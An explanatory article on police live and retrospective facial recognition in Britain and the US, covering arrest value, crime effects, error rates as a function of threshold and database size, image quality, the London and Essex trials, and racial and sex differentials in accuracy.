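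The cameras probably made a big difference in the case of the woman who had been at large for 20 years, since ordinary policing had failed to find her in that time. They probably also helped with the man who had failed to report to a police station, because he had no fixed address where officers could look for him. But another man, arrested on suspicion of breaching his conditions as a registered sex offender, had an address in Croydon, so officers might have found him with a home visit.

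The cost of each additional arrest doubles if half of the people arrested would soon have been caught anyway, and rises tenfold if nine in ten would have been. Earlier arrests still have some value, because a person wanted for violence may hurt somebody in the meantime. Police could estimate how much sooner watchlists lead to arrests by putting a random half of a large group of people wanted for lesser offences on them and comparing how long each half stayed free. Leaving rape suspects off a watchlist for an experiment would be unacceptable, but most of the people police look for are not suspected of rape.

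The value of the arrests also depends on how serious the offences were. Of the 962 people arrested in London, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Metropolitan Police, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. "Wanted by the courts" can mean anyone from a violent offender who has absconded to a shoplifter who missed a hearing.

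The Metropolitan Police emphasise that more than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Garbett argues that police mainly use the technology to arrest people for theft rather than violence. Both could be right, since up to three-quarters of the arrests were for other things. A table of arrests by offence and eventual sentence would be much more informative than either summary.

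The force also points out that more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people arrested were charged or cautioned. This suggests that officers stopped the right people, but it is weaker evidence of the arrests' value, since many of these people were on the watchlist because a court or a detective already had a case against them.

### Does crime fall?

Crime in the Croydon pilot area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell 21%. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads work on live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, cited the fall in crime as evidence that the technology works. The force had claimed a 12% fall halfway through the pilot, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*, so the apparent benefit shrank slightly as the pilot went on.

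There are two good reasons to think the cameras might have contributed. A few people commit a large share of crime, so removing 173 wanted people from one town could reduce crime there. Of the offences linked to the arrests, 61% had taken place in Croydon. The cameras might also deter offenders from the high street even when switched off, because passers-by can't tell whether they are running.

But the comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes over the year. The force gave no figures for a similar area without cameras, where crime might also have fallen. Police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is high tend to improve on their own. Every operation also put extra officers on the street. The cameras ran for about 101 of nearly 4,400 hours, or 2% of the time, so most of any effect would have had to happen while they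 were off.

The Metropolitan Police have linked live recognition to a fall in London's murder rate, though the fall could have many other causes. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who compared earlier live trials, concluded that they had not produced clear evidence of operational benefits, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*.

*Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, combines three studies carried out between January and June 2025, one of which examined whether deployments in Essex affected crime levels, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against live recognition, summarises the result as no noticeable impact on crime during or after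 a deployment.

That result is evidence against the idea that a visiting van deters crime, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A van stays for part of a day, and few crimes happen in one town centre in that time, so a small reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Arresting a prolific offender might also prevent crimes months later or in another town, which a study of the area around the van would miss. On the other hand, the officers who come with a van might reduce crime by their presence alone. A better experiment would send the same number of officers to similar places on randomly chosen days, with the cameras on for half the visits and off for the rest.

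*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, is the most favourable study. It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that facial recognition reduced rates of homicide and serious violence. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in cities that adopt the technology with the change over the same period in cities that have not.

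For example, if the homicide rate falls from 10 to 7 per 100,000 people in cities that adopt facial recognition, and from 10 to 8 in the others, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1 per 100,000, rather than 3. This method is a big improvement on Croydon's before-and-after comparison because it removes any trend that all the cities share.

The method can't separate the effect of facial recognition from that of other changes that happened only in the adopting cities. A police department that buys facial recognition may also be buying street cameras and number-plate readers, hiring analysts or reorganising its detectives. If those changes reduced homicide, the estimated effect of facial recognition would include that reduction. Johnson and colleagues checked that crime had been moving in parallel in the two groups of cities before adoption, which helps, but this check can't detect other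 reforms introduced at the same time as the software.

The reductions were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier, which the researchers take as a sign that its benefits grow over time. That could be true, as detectives gain experience and databases fill up. But the early adopters had the worst software, so it would be slightly surprising if the software explained their larger reductions. Their police departments may simply have been better run.

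A technical problem could also have hidden some of the benefit. When cities adopt the technology at different times, this kind of analysis can compare late adopters with early ones. If the early adopters are still improving because of the technology, the late adopters look worse than they should. In the economics thesis *Facing the Facts*, Taliaferro (2025) used a newer method designed to avoid such comparisons, and had to discuss why results might be statistically insignificant.

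In another thesis, Gao examined Chicago after its police adopted facial recognition in 2013. Of eight types of crime, only vehicle theft was lower when the technology was in use, and homicide showed no relationship with it. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% standard, there is about a one in three chance that at least one would appear significant by luck. The thesis also covers only one city, so other changes there after 2013 could explain the result.

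Conclusions about the effects on different groups also depend on the study's design. The 268-city study found that the technology did not add to racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found larger racial disparities in arrests where police used the technology. Because they used data from a single year, they could not check whether those disparities existed before the software arrived.

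American police in those years used facial recognition almost entirely for retrospective searches, so even a large, real reduction in homicide would be little evidence of what Britain's vans achieve by scanning crowds. A search that identifies a killer from shop camera footage could prevent another killing, regardless of the Essex results on crowd scanning.

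## How the threshold and the size of the database set the error rate

Facial recognition software has no single accuracy figure. How often a program misses people it should find, or wrongly matches strangers, depends on the threshold its owner chooses and the number of faces it searches. In a report card for a fingerprint algorithm, NIST likewise calls one number, such as a hit rate, "inadequate to fully represent accuracy". In live use, the share of alerts that are right also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera.

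### Two overlapping sets of scores

Two pictures of the same person usually get a higher similarity score than pictures of two different people, but in practice the two sets of scores overlap. Any threshold therefore accepts some strangers, rejects some correct matches, or does both.

With good pictures, the overlap can be very small. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) at the National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace, the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The 405 participants were mostly extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. Mansfield used their photographs to run about 4,000 searches of a database that held roughly 178,000 police custody pictures plus pictures of the participants.

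Excluding one pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. In 13 searches, the right person scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold just above 0.653 would have excluded every false match except the one between the twins, but it would also have rejected those 13 correct matches. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is normal for two pictures of the same person, so no practical threshold could separate them.

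The overlap is larger in street video. The participants also walked past live cameras about 4,000 times during five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Mansfield later ran the recordings through NeoFace at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Passes recognised, when the person was on the watchlist | Passes that matched a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
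| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% |

The false match rates are high because the test used a watchlist of 178,000 pictures, about 20 times as long as any the two forces had used on the street. A normal watchlist would have produced almost no false matches to count.

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 finds nine more of every 100 wanted people but produces nearly five times as many false matches. Raising it to 0.64 removes the false matches but finds six fewer of every 100 wanted people. Neither setting is more accurate than the other. Police might reasonably accept dozens of false alerts a day when looking for a kidnapper, but not when looking for people who skipped minor court hearings. *Face Recognition* (Grother, NIST, 2026) describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

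Error rates also depend on how clear a face must be before NeoFace will compare it. When Mansfield relaxed this requirement for the London recordings, recognition at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, while the number of false matches rose from ten to twelve. Mansfield's headline figure for live recognition, 89%, therefore depends on this setting as well as on the threshold.

### Why bigger databases produce more false matches

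Let f be the probability that comparing two different people gives a score above the threshold. The comparison then avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers avoids one every time with probability (1 − f)^N. The probability of at least one false match is therefore:

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is much smaller than 1, the false positive rate is very close to N × f, so a database ten times as large gives about ten times the false positive rate. Grother uses the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list. If 10,000 honest people visit in a day, about five will be wrongly matched.

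One in a million is also the false match rate that Apple claims for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones. It is excellent for a one-to-one comparison, but in a retrospective search of ten million faces, the same rate gives:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates

If one pair of strangers in a million scores above the threshold, a search of ten million faces has a 99.995% chance of returning at least one false match. Even if the right person is in the database and scores above the threshold, about ten of the eleven people on the list will be innocent. With the same threshold, a search of 10,000 faces would produce a false match only 1% of the time, and a search of one million would do so 63% of the time. Reducing the rate for ten million faces to 1% would require a threshold that only one pair of strangers in a billion exceeded.

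Real comparisons are not independent, because some people resemble an unusually large number of others. In Mansfield's retrospective searches, one participant scored above 0.60 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. The twelve false matches in the street recordings came from only seven people. This clustering leaves the average at ten false candidates, but more searches return none and a few return many. Someone whose face often produces false matches could also be stopped repeatedly, even by a system with a very low average error rate.

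The formula also assumes that the database contains random strangers. A national database will contain the siblings of many suspects, and siblings are more likely than strangers to score highly. Grother adds that some algorithms don't follow the formula, and that their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the database grows. They presumably adjust each score based on the others, which works much like raising the threshold.

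The usual remedy for a bigger database is to raise the threshold, but this also loses some correct matches. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of March 2023 NIST results by the software company Neurotechnology, gives an example. NIST set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.26% of the people it should have found among 1.6 million mugshots, and 0.65% among 12 million. The miss rate of the best algorithm in the test rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so good software can avoid most of the extra misses, at least with mugshots.

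Whether a bigger database is worth the extra false matches depends on whom the police add. If a burglar probably lives nearby, adding five million people from the other end of the country brings in many look-alikes but few plausible suspects.

### Searches with no threshold

The retrospective searches that Mansfield tested used no threshold and returned the top 200 faces. If the right person is missing from the database, all 200 are wrong. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Only the person reviewing the list can then prevent a false match, by rejecting every face on it.

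A perfect result is therefore easy to misread. In all of Mansfield's roughly 4,000 retrospective searches, the right person came top of the list, a true positive identification rate of 100%. But everyone Mansfield searched for was in the database. If Mansfield had removed their pictures and repeated the searches, a stranger would have come top every time.

British police ran roughly 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. If 40% of them were for people with no picture in the database, about 100,000 searches could have returned only the wrong people. The true share is hard to determine because a failed search looks much the same whether the person was absent from the database or the software missed them.

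Without a threshold, the list stays the same length as the database grows, but the wrong faces on it become more convincing. The closest of ten million strangers will usually look more like the person in the probe image than the closest of ten thousand, so the reviewer and any witness who later sees the stranger's picture are more likely to make a mistake.

There is still good reason to search without a threshold, because a poor picture lowers the right person's score and a strict threshold can then exclude them. NIST's 2023 test included photographs from immigration kiosks, where travellers often look down at the screen. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 24.12% of people in these photographs with a threshold and 5.10% without one. A detective with one bad picture of a murderer would sensibly look through a page of mostly wrong candidates rather than accept about a one in five chance that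 the threshold excludes the right one.

That argument is much weaker when an officer photographs somebody on the spot. NeoFace used no threshold for these searches either, and returned the six closest faces. Mansfield's test included 1,143 photographs taken with the kind of phone that officers used. A threshold of 0.66 would have rejected every stranger except the identical twin and missed the right person only five times, when an officer could have taken another photograph. Real databases can be much larger than 178,000 pictures, so the threshold might have to be higher, but the test suggests that police could stop showing officers six strangers and still rarely miss the right person.

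Even a low threshold can shorten the list that a person has to review, and NIST's report cards now include figures for this, according to ID Tech Wire. But a threshold helps only if it stays fixed, because an investigator who keeps lowering it until somebody appears is in effect searching without one. In Grother's illustration of a Clearview search, a threshold of 45 returns nobody, but the investigator can lower it to 42 and get two leads.

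### What NIST's current results measure

NIST runs its one-to-many tests in two modes, which NIST (2021) labels by their threshold, T. In investigation mode (T = 0) there is no threshold, and a search fails if the right person is not the top result. In identification mode (T > 0), a search fails if the right person does not score above the threshold. Investigation mode resembles a detective's search, while identification mode is closer to a live camera, which must not raise an alert when nobody on the watchlist is there.

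The modes give different results for the same software and pictures. In the 2023 round, the best miss rates on 12 million mugshots were 0.10% in investigation mode and 0.12% in identification mode. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* points out that every search in investigation mode returns a candidate. Investigation mode therefore has no useful false positive rate.

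NEC (2026) reports that its software had the lowest error rate, 0.06%, in identification mode on pictures of 12 million people in NIST's results of 13 February 2026. It missed about six people in every 10,000 searches for someone in the database. The term "error rate" is misleading because it leaves out false positives. In a footnote about the previous year's result, NEC (2025) explains that the pictures are mugshots and that the figure is the miss rate when the false positive rate is 0.3%. If NIST kept that setting in 2026, NEC's software was five times as likely to return a stranger when the right person was absent as to miss the right person when present.

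A 0.3% false positive rate over 12 million faces is strict, since by the N × f rule only about one pair of strangers in four billion scores above the threshold. But Clearview's collection holds 50 billion web pictures, according to the US Army's purchase documents. At the same threshold, each search of it would return about 12 pictures of strangers, some of which could show the same person. Clearview would need a stricter threshold to return fewer of them, and would then miss more true matches.

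The best error rates have fallen a great deal. NEC (2019) reported an error rate of 0.5% with 12 million people in NIST's 2018 test, although NIST may have used a different false positive rate then. NEC (2024) reported 0.12%, and the figure for March 2025 was 0.07%. Recent gains are small partly because few errors remain. Some of those errors come from police records rather than the software, as Grother notes. The records sometimes list one person under two names, and a correct match between the two then counts as false.

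NEC may no longer be in the lead. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in every mugshot category in identification mode, including the one with 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since 2025, but the announcement gives no error rates, so the cut could mean ten fewer misses in 10,000 or a hundred fewer. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that a little-known American company, TrueSight Laboratories, then rose up the rankings in September.

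The order of the leading suppliers matters less than it used to because the gaps between them are narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). The difference between 0.07% and 0.06% is one search in 10,000, and only for good pictures of people who are in the database. A police force would probably gain more from choosing its threshold carefully than from switching between the top few suppliers.

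### How many live alerts are right

For live recognition at a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield estimated one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 pictures on the watchlist, and one per 60,000 with 1,000 pictures. The estimates come from the twelve false matches in about 4,000 passes against 178,000 pictures, a rate of 0.30%. Mansfield used the N × f rule to scale that rate, dividing it by 17.8 for the longer watchlist and by 178 for the shorter one.

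The rate for the longer watchlist is based on only twelve matches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,400 to one in 11,500. That range allows only for chance, and the real uncertainty is wider because the matches came from seven people.

The results were still far better than those of earlier versions of NeoFace, which recognised about 72% of people on the watchlist and gave one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. The earlier tests used watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 pictures, so these figures understate the improvement. With watchlists of equal length, the newer version would produce roughly 15 to 30 times fewer false alerts.

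Now suppose that 60,000 people walk past a camera in a day, a busy day by the standards of the five deployments. The longer watchlist gives about ten false alerts and the shorter one gives about one. If W wanted people walk past and the software recognises 89% of them, then:

share of alerts that are right = 0.89W ÷ (0.89W + false alerts)

| Wanted people who pass | Correct alerts | Share right, 10,000 on watchlist | Share right, 1,000 on watchlist |
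|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 47% | 90% |
| 50 | 44.5 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 89 | 90% | 99% |

The software is the same in every row. With the longer watchlist and one wanted person in the crowd, police could truthfully report a false alert rate of 0.017% on a day when more than nine in ten alerts were wrong. This is the base-rate problem. When almost nobody in a crowd is wanted, even a very low false alert rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

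A shorter watchlist helps less than the table might suggest. If police cut the list from 10,000 to 1,000 at random, the number of wanted people who pass the camera also falls, perhaps from ten to one, and the share of alerts that are correct stays at 47%. Nine fewer people are wrongly stopped, but police also make fewer arrests. The share rises only if police remove people who are unlikely to pass the camera, such as those believed to live in another city.

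The threshold makes a large difference too. With 10,000 pictures on the watchlist, ten wanted people in the crowd and the stricter face-detection settings, a threshold of 0.60 would give about eight false alerts, and half of all alerts would be correct. A threshold of 0.56 would find roughly one more wanted person but give 39 false alerts, and only 19% of all alerts would be correct. A threshold of 0.62 would give at most two or three false alerts. Mansfield recommended 0.60 or above where possible, partly because the false matches at lower settings disproportionately affected Black people.

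London's published results are much better than these estimates. The ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 amount to one per 300,000 faces, and there were 96 arrests for each one. The objection that most live alerts are wrong does not fit those figures. The force may have used a higher threshold, shorter watchlists or newer software than Mansfield assumed. A higher threshold would also have made the cameras miss more wanted people.

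The share of correct alerts could fall as police take live recognition to quieter places where a smaller share of passers-by are wanted, even if the software doesn't change. Police in London made one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. If only one in every 60,000 faces in a town belonged to a wanted person, and the software had London's false alert rate and Mansfield's 89% recognition rate, about 82% of alerts would be correct. That would still be a good result, but nearly one alert in five would be for the wrong person.

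## How accuracy falls with poor images and street conditions

The best accuracy figures for facial recognition come from mugshots, where the person faces the camera in even light. Shop and street cameras rarely take pictures like that. When the picture is poor, a search that returns only matches above a set similarity score misses more people. A search that lists the closest candidates whatever their score may rank the right person lower or leave them off the list.

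### What makes a face hard to match

Testers measure a face's resolution by the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils. American forensic guidance cited in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) says software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels. A high-definition camera produces frames 1,920 pixels wide. If the frame covers a five-metre width of the shop where a thief is standing, eyes about 6.3 centimetres apart will be only 24 pixels apart. To get 64 pixels, the frame would have to cover less than two metres, which suits a camera over a till but not one meant to watch the whole shop. Enlarging the face afterwards adds pixels without adding detail.

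*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) varied the contrast, brightness, blur, resolution and head angle of computer-generated faces. Blur and low resolution reduced accuracy the most. The software missed more people as the pictures got worse, but false positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. This makes sense for a search with a threshold, since a badly blurred face may not resemble anybody closely enough to exceed it. British retrospective searches have no threshold, so this effect offers little protection against false positives there.

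*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) tested two popular neural networks on picking a person out of a controlled lineup, with variations that included hats, sunglasses, noise and heavy compression. Accuracy fell from over 95% on standard tests to as low as 65%. Police can buy better software now, so the 65% figure doesn't predict how a current product would perform.

The high miss rate for immigration kiosk photographs in NIST's 2023 test suggests that head angle is a problem for commercial software too. Masks also cause misses. In 2020 NIST drew digital masks on photographs and found that the best algorithms' failure rate in one-to-one comparisons rose from about 0.3% to 5%. Many otherwise good algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. Developers have since trained their networks on masked faces, so newer products should do better.

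Compression does the most harm to small faces. To save space, recorders commonly divide each frame into blocks, often eight pixels square, and discard fine detail within them. A face with 24 pixels between the eyes is only about seven blocks wide, so little of its detail may remain. The number of missed matches caused by compression alone is hard to estimate, because the same faces are often also blurred and badly lit.

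Faces also change between photographs. *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (Best-Rowden and Jain, 2018) examined repeated mugshots of thousands of people. Similarity scores fell over time, but commercial software could still recognise 99% of people after about six years. An old mugshot is a bigger problem when the new picture is also poor, because ageing and poor image quality both lower the similarity score. Essex Police tell officers to consider how much someone has aged before adding an old photograph to a watchlist. They also warn that taller people can block the camera's view of shorter ones, which makes children harder to find in a crowd.

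Poor pictures in the database can cause false matches as well as misses. After three false alerts in a short period, Essex Police traced the fault to poor watchlist photographs and set the software to reject faces smaller than 100 pixels. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Regulators said it had used low-quality pictures in its system for spotting shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl after false matches. Regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its shops for five years.

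### Edited photographs, sketches and celebrity look-alikes

Some American police departments have responded to a bad probe image by altering it or searching with a different one. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school documented the practice in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). In April 2017 a New York shop camera recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The picture produced no useful match, but a detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with a photograph of Harrelson. They chose a man from the results, and officers arrested him. New York police also used a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player to search for an assault suspect.

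In other cases they edited the original picture. They covered an open mouth with closed lips from a model's photograph, and replaced closed eyes with somebody else's open ones. If a camera had caught only part of a face, they could fill in the rest by mirroring that part.

Cropping or brightening a picture makes existing information easier for the software to use, but pasting in a stranger's mouth adds false information. The template that the software creates from the picture then partly describes the stranger. AI tools that sharpen blurred faces can also add false information, because they fill in plausible details learned from other people.

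Police can argue that the result is only an investigative lead and that an officer can compare the candidates with the original picture. This defence would be stronger if departments counted how often altered pictures led to the right person. The Harrelson search is famous partly because it ended in an arrest, so it is little guide to how often such searches fail.

Some evidence suggests that facial recognition works poorly on sketches. In a test that Garvie cites, software searched 10,000 photographs for the person in each sketch and ranked the right person in the top 200 only 4.1% to 6.7% of the time. Choosing 200 photographs at random would have included the right person 2% of the time. At least half a dozen American police departments still allowed sketch searches in 2019.

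Washington State has one of the clearest rules. Since July 2021, its police may not use facial recognition to identify someone from a sketch or other manually produced image, or substantively manipulate a picture in a way inconsistent with the supplier's intended use and training of the software. The rule allows ordinary corrections, but it depends on suppliers setting sensible limits. Most American states have no comparable law, so individual departments decide.

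### The early London trials

London's Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition in public ten times between August 2016 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, examined the last six trials for *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* (2019). They could confirm only eight of the 42 alerts in Soho, Romford and Stratford as correct.

The result became famous as an error rate of 81%. Officers stopped 22 people, and 14 of them (64%) were the wrong person, which is still very bad. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) described the 81% as people whom the system misidentified and officers wrongly stopped, but that figure includes 16 alerts that officers rejected after looking at the pictures and four people they lost in the crowd.

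The police reported an error rate of 0.1%. Verdict explains that the police divided the number of wrong alerts by the number of people scanned, while the reviewers divided it by the total number of alerts.

The 81% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because London's cameras have since improved to about one false alert per 300,000 faces. But neither figure measures how many wanted people the cameras missed. The two recent tests of the system in Essex did measure this, with very different results.

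### Two tests of Corsight's Apollo 4

Essex Police use Corsight's Apollo 4 and set its threshold at 55. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on the street video that Mansfield had collected in London and Cardiff in 2022, so the cameras and crowds were the same as in the earlier test of NEC's software.

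The test covered 401 recruited people aged 12 to 76, who made nearly 4,000 passes. On the day of each walk, they posed for a good custody-style photograph without glasses or a mask. Staff asked them to walk normally, but not to look down at their phones or bunch into one large group. All five days were bright and sunny, and several people wore sunhats or sunglasses.

Wilding and Booth report that a University of Cambridge team sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans during a working deployment in Chelmsford. The system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, a summary of a news story, quotes the Cambridge report's count of 2,251 observations and six false positives.

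| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| Setting | Replayed 2022 video from London and Cardiff | Working police vans in Chelmsford |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| False positives | 7, with 180,000 watchlist pictures | 6 |

The laboratory's seven false alerts came from just three people. Its watchlist was about 80 times as long as those in Essex, so the laboratory estimated a rate of one false alert per 57,000 passers-by for a list of 1,800 pictures. Essex Police describe the risk as less than 0.2%, or fewer than one in 57,000, but the first figure is about 100 times the second. The 0.2% matches the laboratory's result for 180,000 pictures, while the one in 57,000 is its estimate for 1,800.

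Six false positives in 2,251 observations is a rate of about one in 375, far higher than the laboratory's estimate. The comparison is fair only if all six occurred at threshold 55, but the Cambridge researchers tried several thresholds. Essex's normal deployments have produced false alerts at a far lower rate than one in 375.

### Why one test found 89% and the other 51%

Both figures are for a threshold of 55, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Even at 63, the recognition rate in the laboratory was 83.1%. The gap of almost 39 percentage points is also much too large to be due to chance with this many observations.

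Conditions at the laboratory's own sites made a moderate difference to recognition, which ranged from 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. On Oxford Street it was 91% a week later and 85% two days after that. Different people took part each day, which accounts for some of the variation, but every result was far above Cambridge's.

The good reference photographs probably raised the laboratory's score, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Cambridge also needed pictures of its actors and had little reason to use very old ones. The laboratory's instructions to walkers probably helped too, especially the one about phones.

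The most likely causes are the vans' cameras and the light in Chelmsford. A camera mounted too high captures more of people's foreheads, and one with too wide a view records each face in too few pixels. Live processing could also miss frames that a computer would have time to examine in a recording. Nobody has published a test that separates these causes.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether the problem lies in the pictures or in the live processing. Police could record video from an Essex van while volunteers walk past, and later replay it through the same software. The pictures would be at fault if the replay also recognised only half of the volunteers, and the live processing would be if it recognised nearly 90%. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, recommended that the force bring the two research teams together to look for an explanation.

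For now, Cambridge's figure is the better guide to how well the system worked in Essex, because it came from the force's own vans. The system made 145 correct alerts in 16 recent Essex deployments. At the laboratory's recognition rate, that would imply it also missed people on the watchlist about 17 times as they passed, compared with about 140 times at Cambridge's rate. Both tests probably overstate the system's accuracy, because volunteers, unlike some wanted people, have no reason to hide their faces.

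### Who the cameras recognised

The system in the Cambridge test was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than others, and more likely to recognise men than women. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), an AI-written article, puts the advantage for Black participants at 27% over all others and 31% over white participants. If those are simple ratios of recognition rates, the system recognised about 60% of Black participants and 46% of white participants.

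This reverses the usual complaint that facial recognition works worse on Black faces, but the difference can still be unfair. If 100 Black and 100 white people wanted for the same offence walked past, police would get about 60 chances to stop the Black suspects and 46 to stop the white ones. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, thought the difference should be investigated further.

The laboratory found a difference in the same direction, with 94% of passes by Black men recognised and 86% of those by white men, but the variation between groups was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the groups were equal, because the overall gap between Black and white participants was about three percentage points, which the test was too small to detect reliably. Some of the gap may also have come from the conditions, because more Black participants attended on the day with the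 best results.

Harder conditions would widen such a gap even if the software stayed the same. A group with a slightly lower average score loses few matches when nearly everybody scores well above the threshold, but many more when half of people fall below it. If scores follow a bell curve, the laboratory's three-point gap would grow to about seven points at Cambridge's overall recognition rate. That is about half the gap implied by the news figures, so conditions could explain much of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

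Four of Cambridge's six false positives involved Black participants, who made up 24% of observations, a more familiar pattern. If the six were independent, an imbalance that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right for six cases.

The laboratory's seven false alerts at threshold 55 involved just three people, all Black or Asian, which is too few to prove a difference between groups. The difference became clear at lower thresholds. At 50, 2.67% of passes by Black women produced a false alert with the 180,000-picture watchlist, while no white participant produced any. The laboratory judged this threshold acceptable with a watchlist of 1,800 pictures but inequitable with 18,000, because the false alert rate for Black women would then exceed the national guideline of one per 1,000 people.

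Lowering the threshold may therefore narrow the gap in recognition rates but widen the gap in false alerts. The system finds more wanted people in every group, and groups with lower recognition rates can gain the most, but the extra false alerts mainly affect Black women.

### Essex pauses and starts again

Essex Police last used the system on 26 August 2025 before pausing it. They had received the Cambridge results first, and the laboratory's report arrived three months later. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published an audit of the force.

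By the time of the pause, the force had been scanning crowds for a year with weak evidence about its software. In its earlier equality assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives fair, according to Biometric Update. That number came from tests of NEC's software, but Corsight's software uses a different scale. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had supplied.

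The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering the threshold below 55. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, to help interpret the two studies. He advised against a threshold below 50 except in exceptional cases, and against one above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. The force could use 51, but Taylor doubted that finding 1.7% more people was worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

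That rise matches the laboratory's results with 180,000 pictures. With a watchlist of about 2,200, as in Essex, it would mean roughly one extra false alert every two deployments, in return for one extra correct alert every three to six. Taylor's advice still looks reasonable on those numbers. There would probably be fewer extra false alerts in practice, because most people in Essex are white and the laboratory's false alerts came overwhelmingly from Black and Asian participants. Most of the extra false alerts that did occur would affect the county's ethnic minorities.

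The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight had changed its software to reduce the disparity and was working on further improvements. If Essex now uses a newer version, neither test measured the exact software running in its vans.

Corsight reported no false matches in the first 353,000 faces after the restart. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but it can't show whether the system still recognises some groups more often than others. The force's review of earlier alerts and arrests found no disparity, but it couldn't settle this either, because people the system misses don't appear in those records. Essex Police also don't routinely record the demographic make-up of their watchlists. They would have to send volunteers past the vans again to find out whether the gap has closed.

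## Differences in error rates by race, sex and age

Facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. A gap in error rates between groups defined by race, sex or age is called a demographic differential. In police work, gaps in false positive rates matter most, because a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect.

### Gender Shades and the studies that followed

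Researchers have known about these gaps for more than 30 years. A 2011 study found that Western algorithms were more accurate on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms were more accurate on East Asian faces.

The subject became widely known in 2018 through *Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. The programs were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women.

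People often quote those figures as error rates for facial recognition, but they come from facial analysis programs, which never compared one face with another. In response to the study, Microsoft balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

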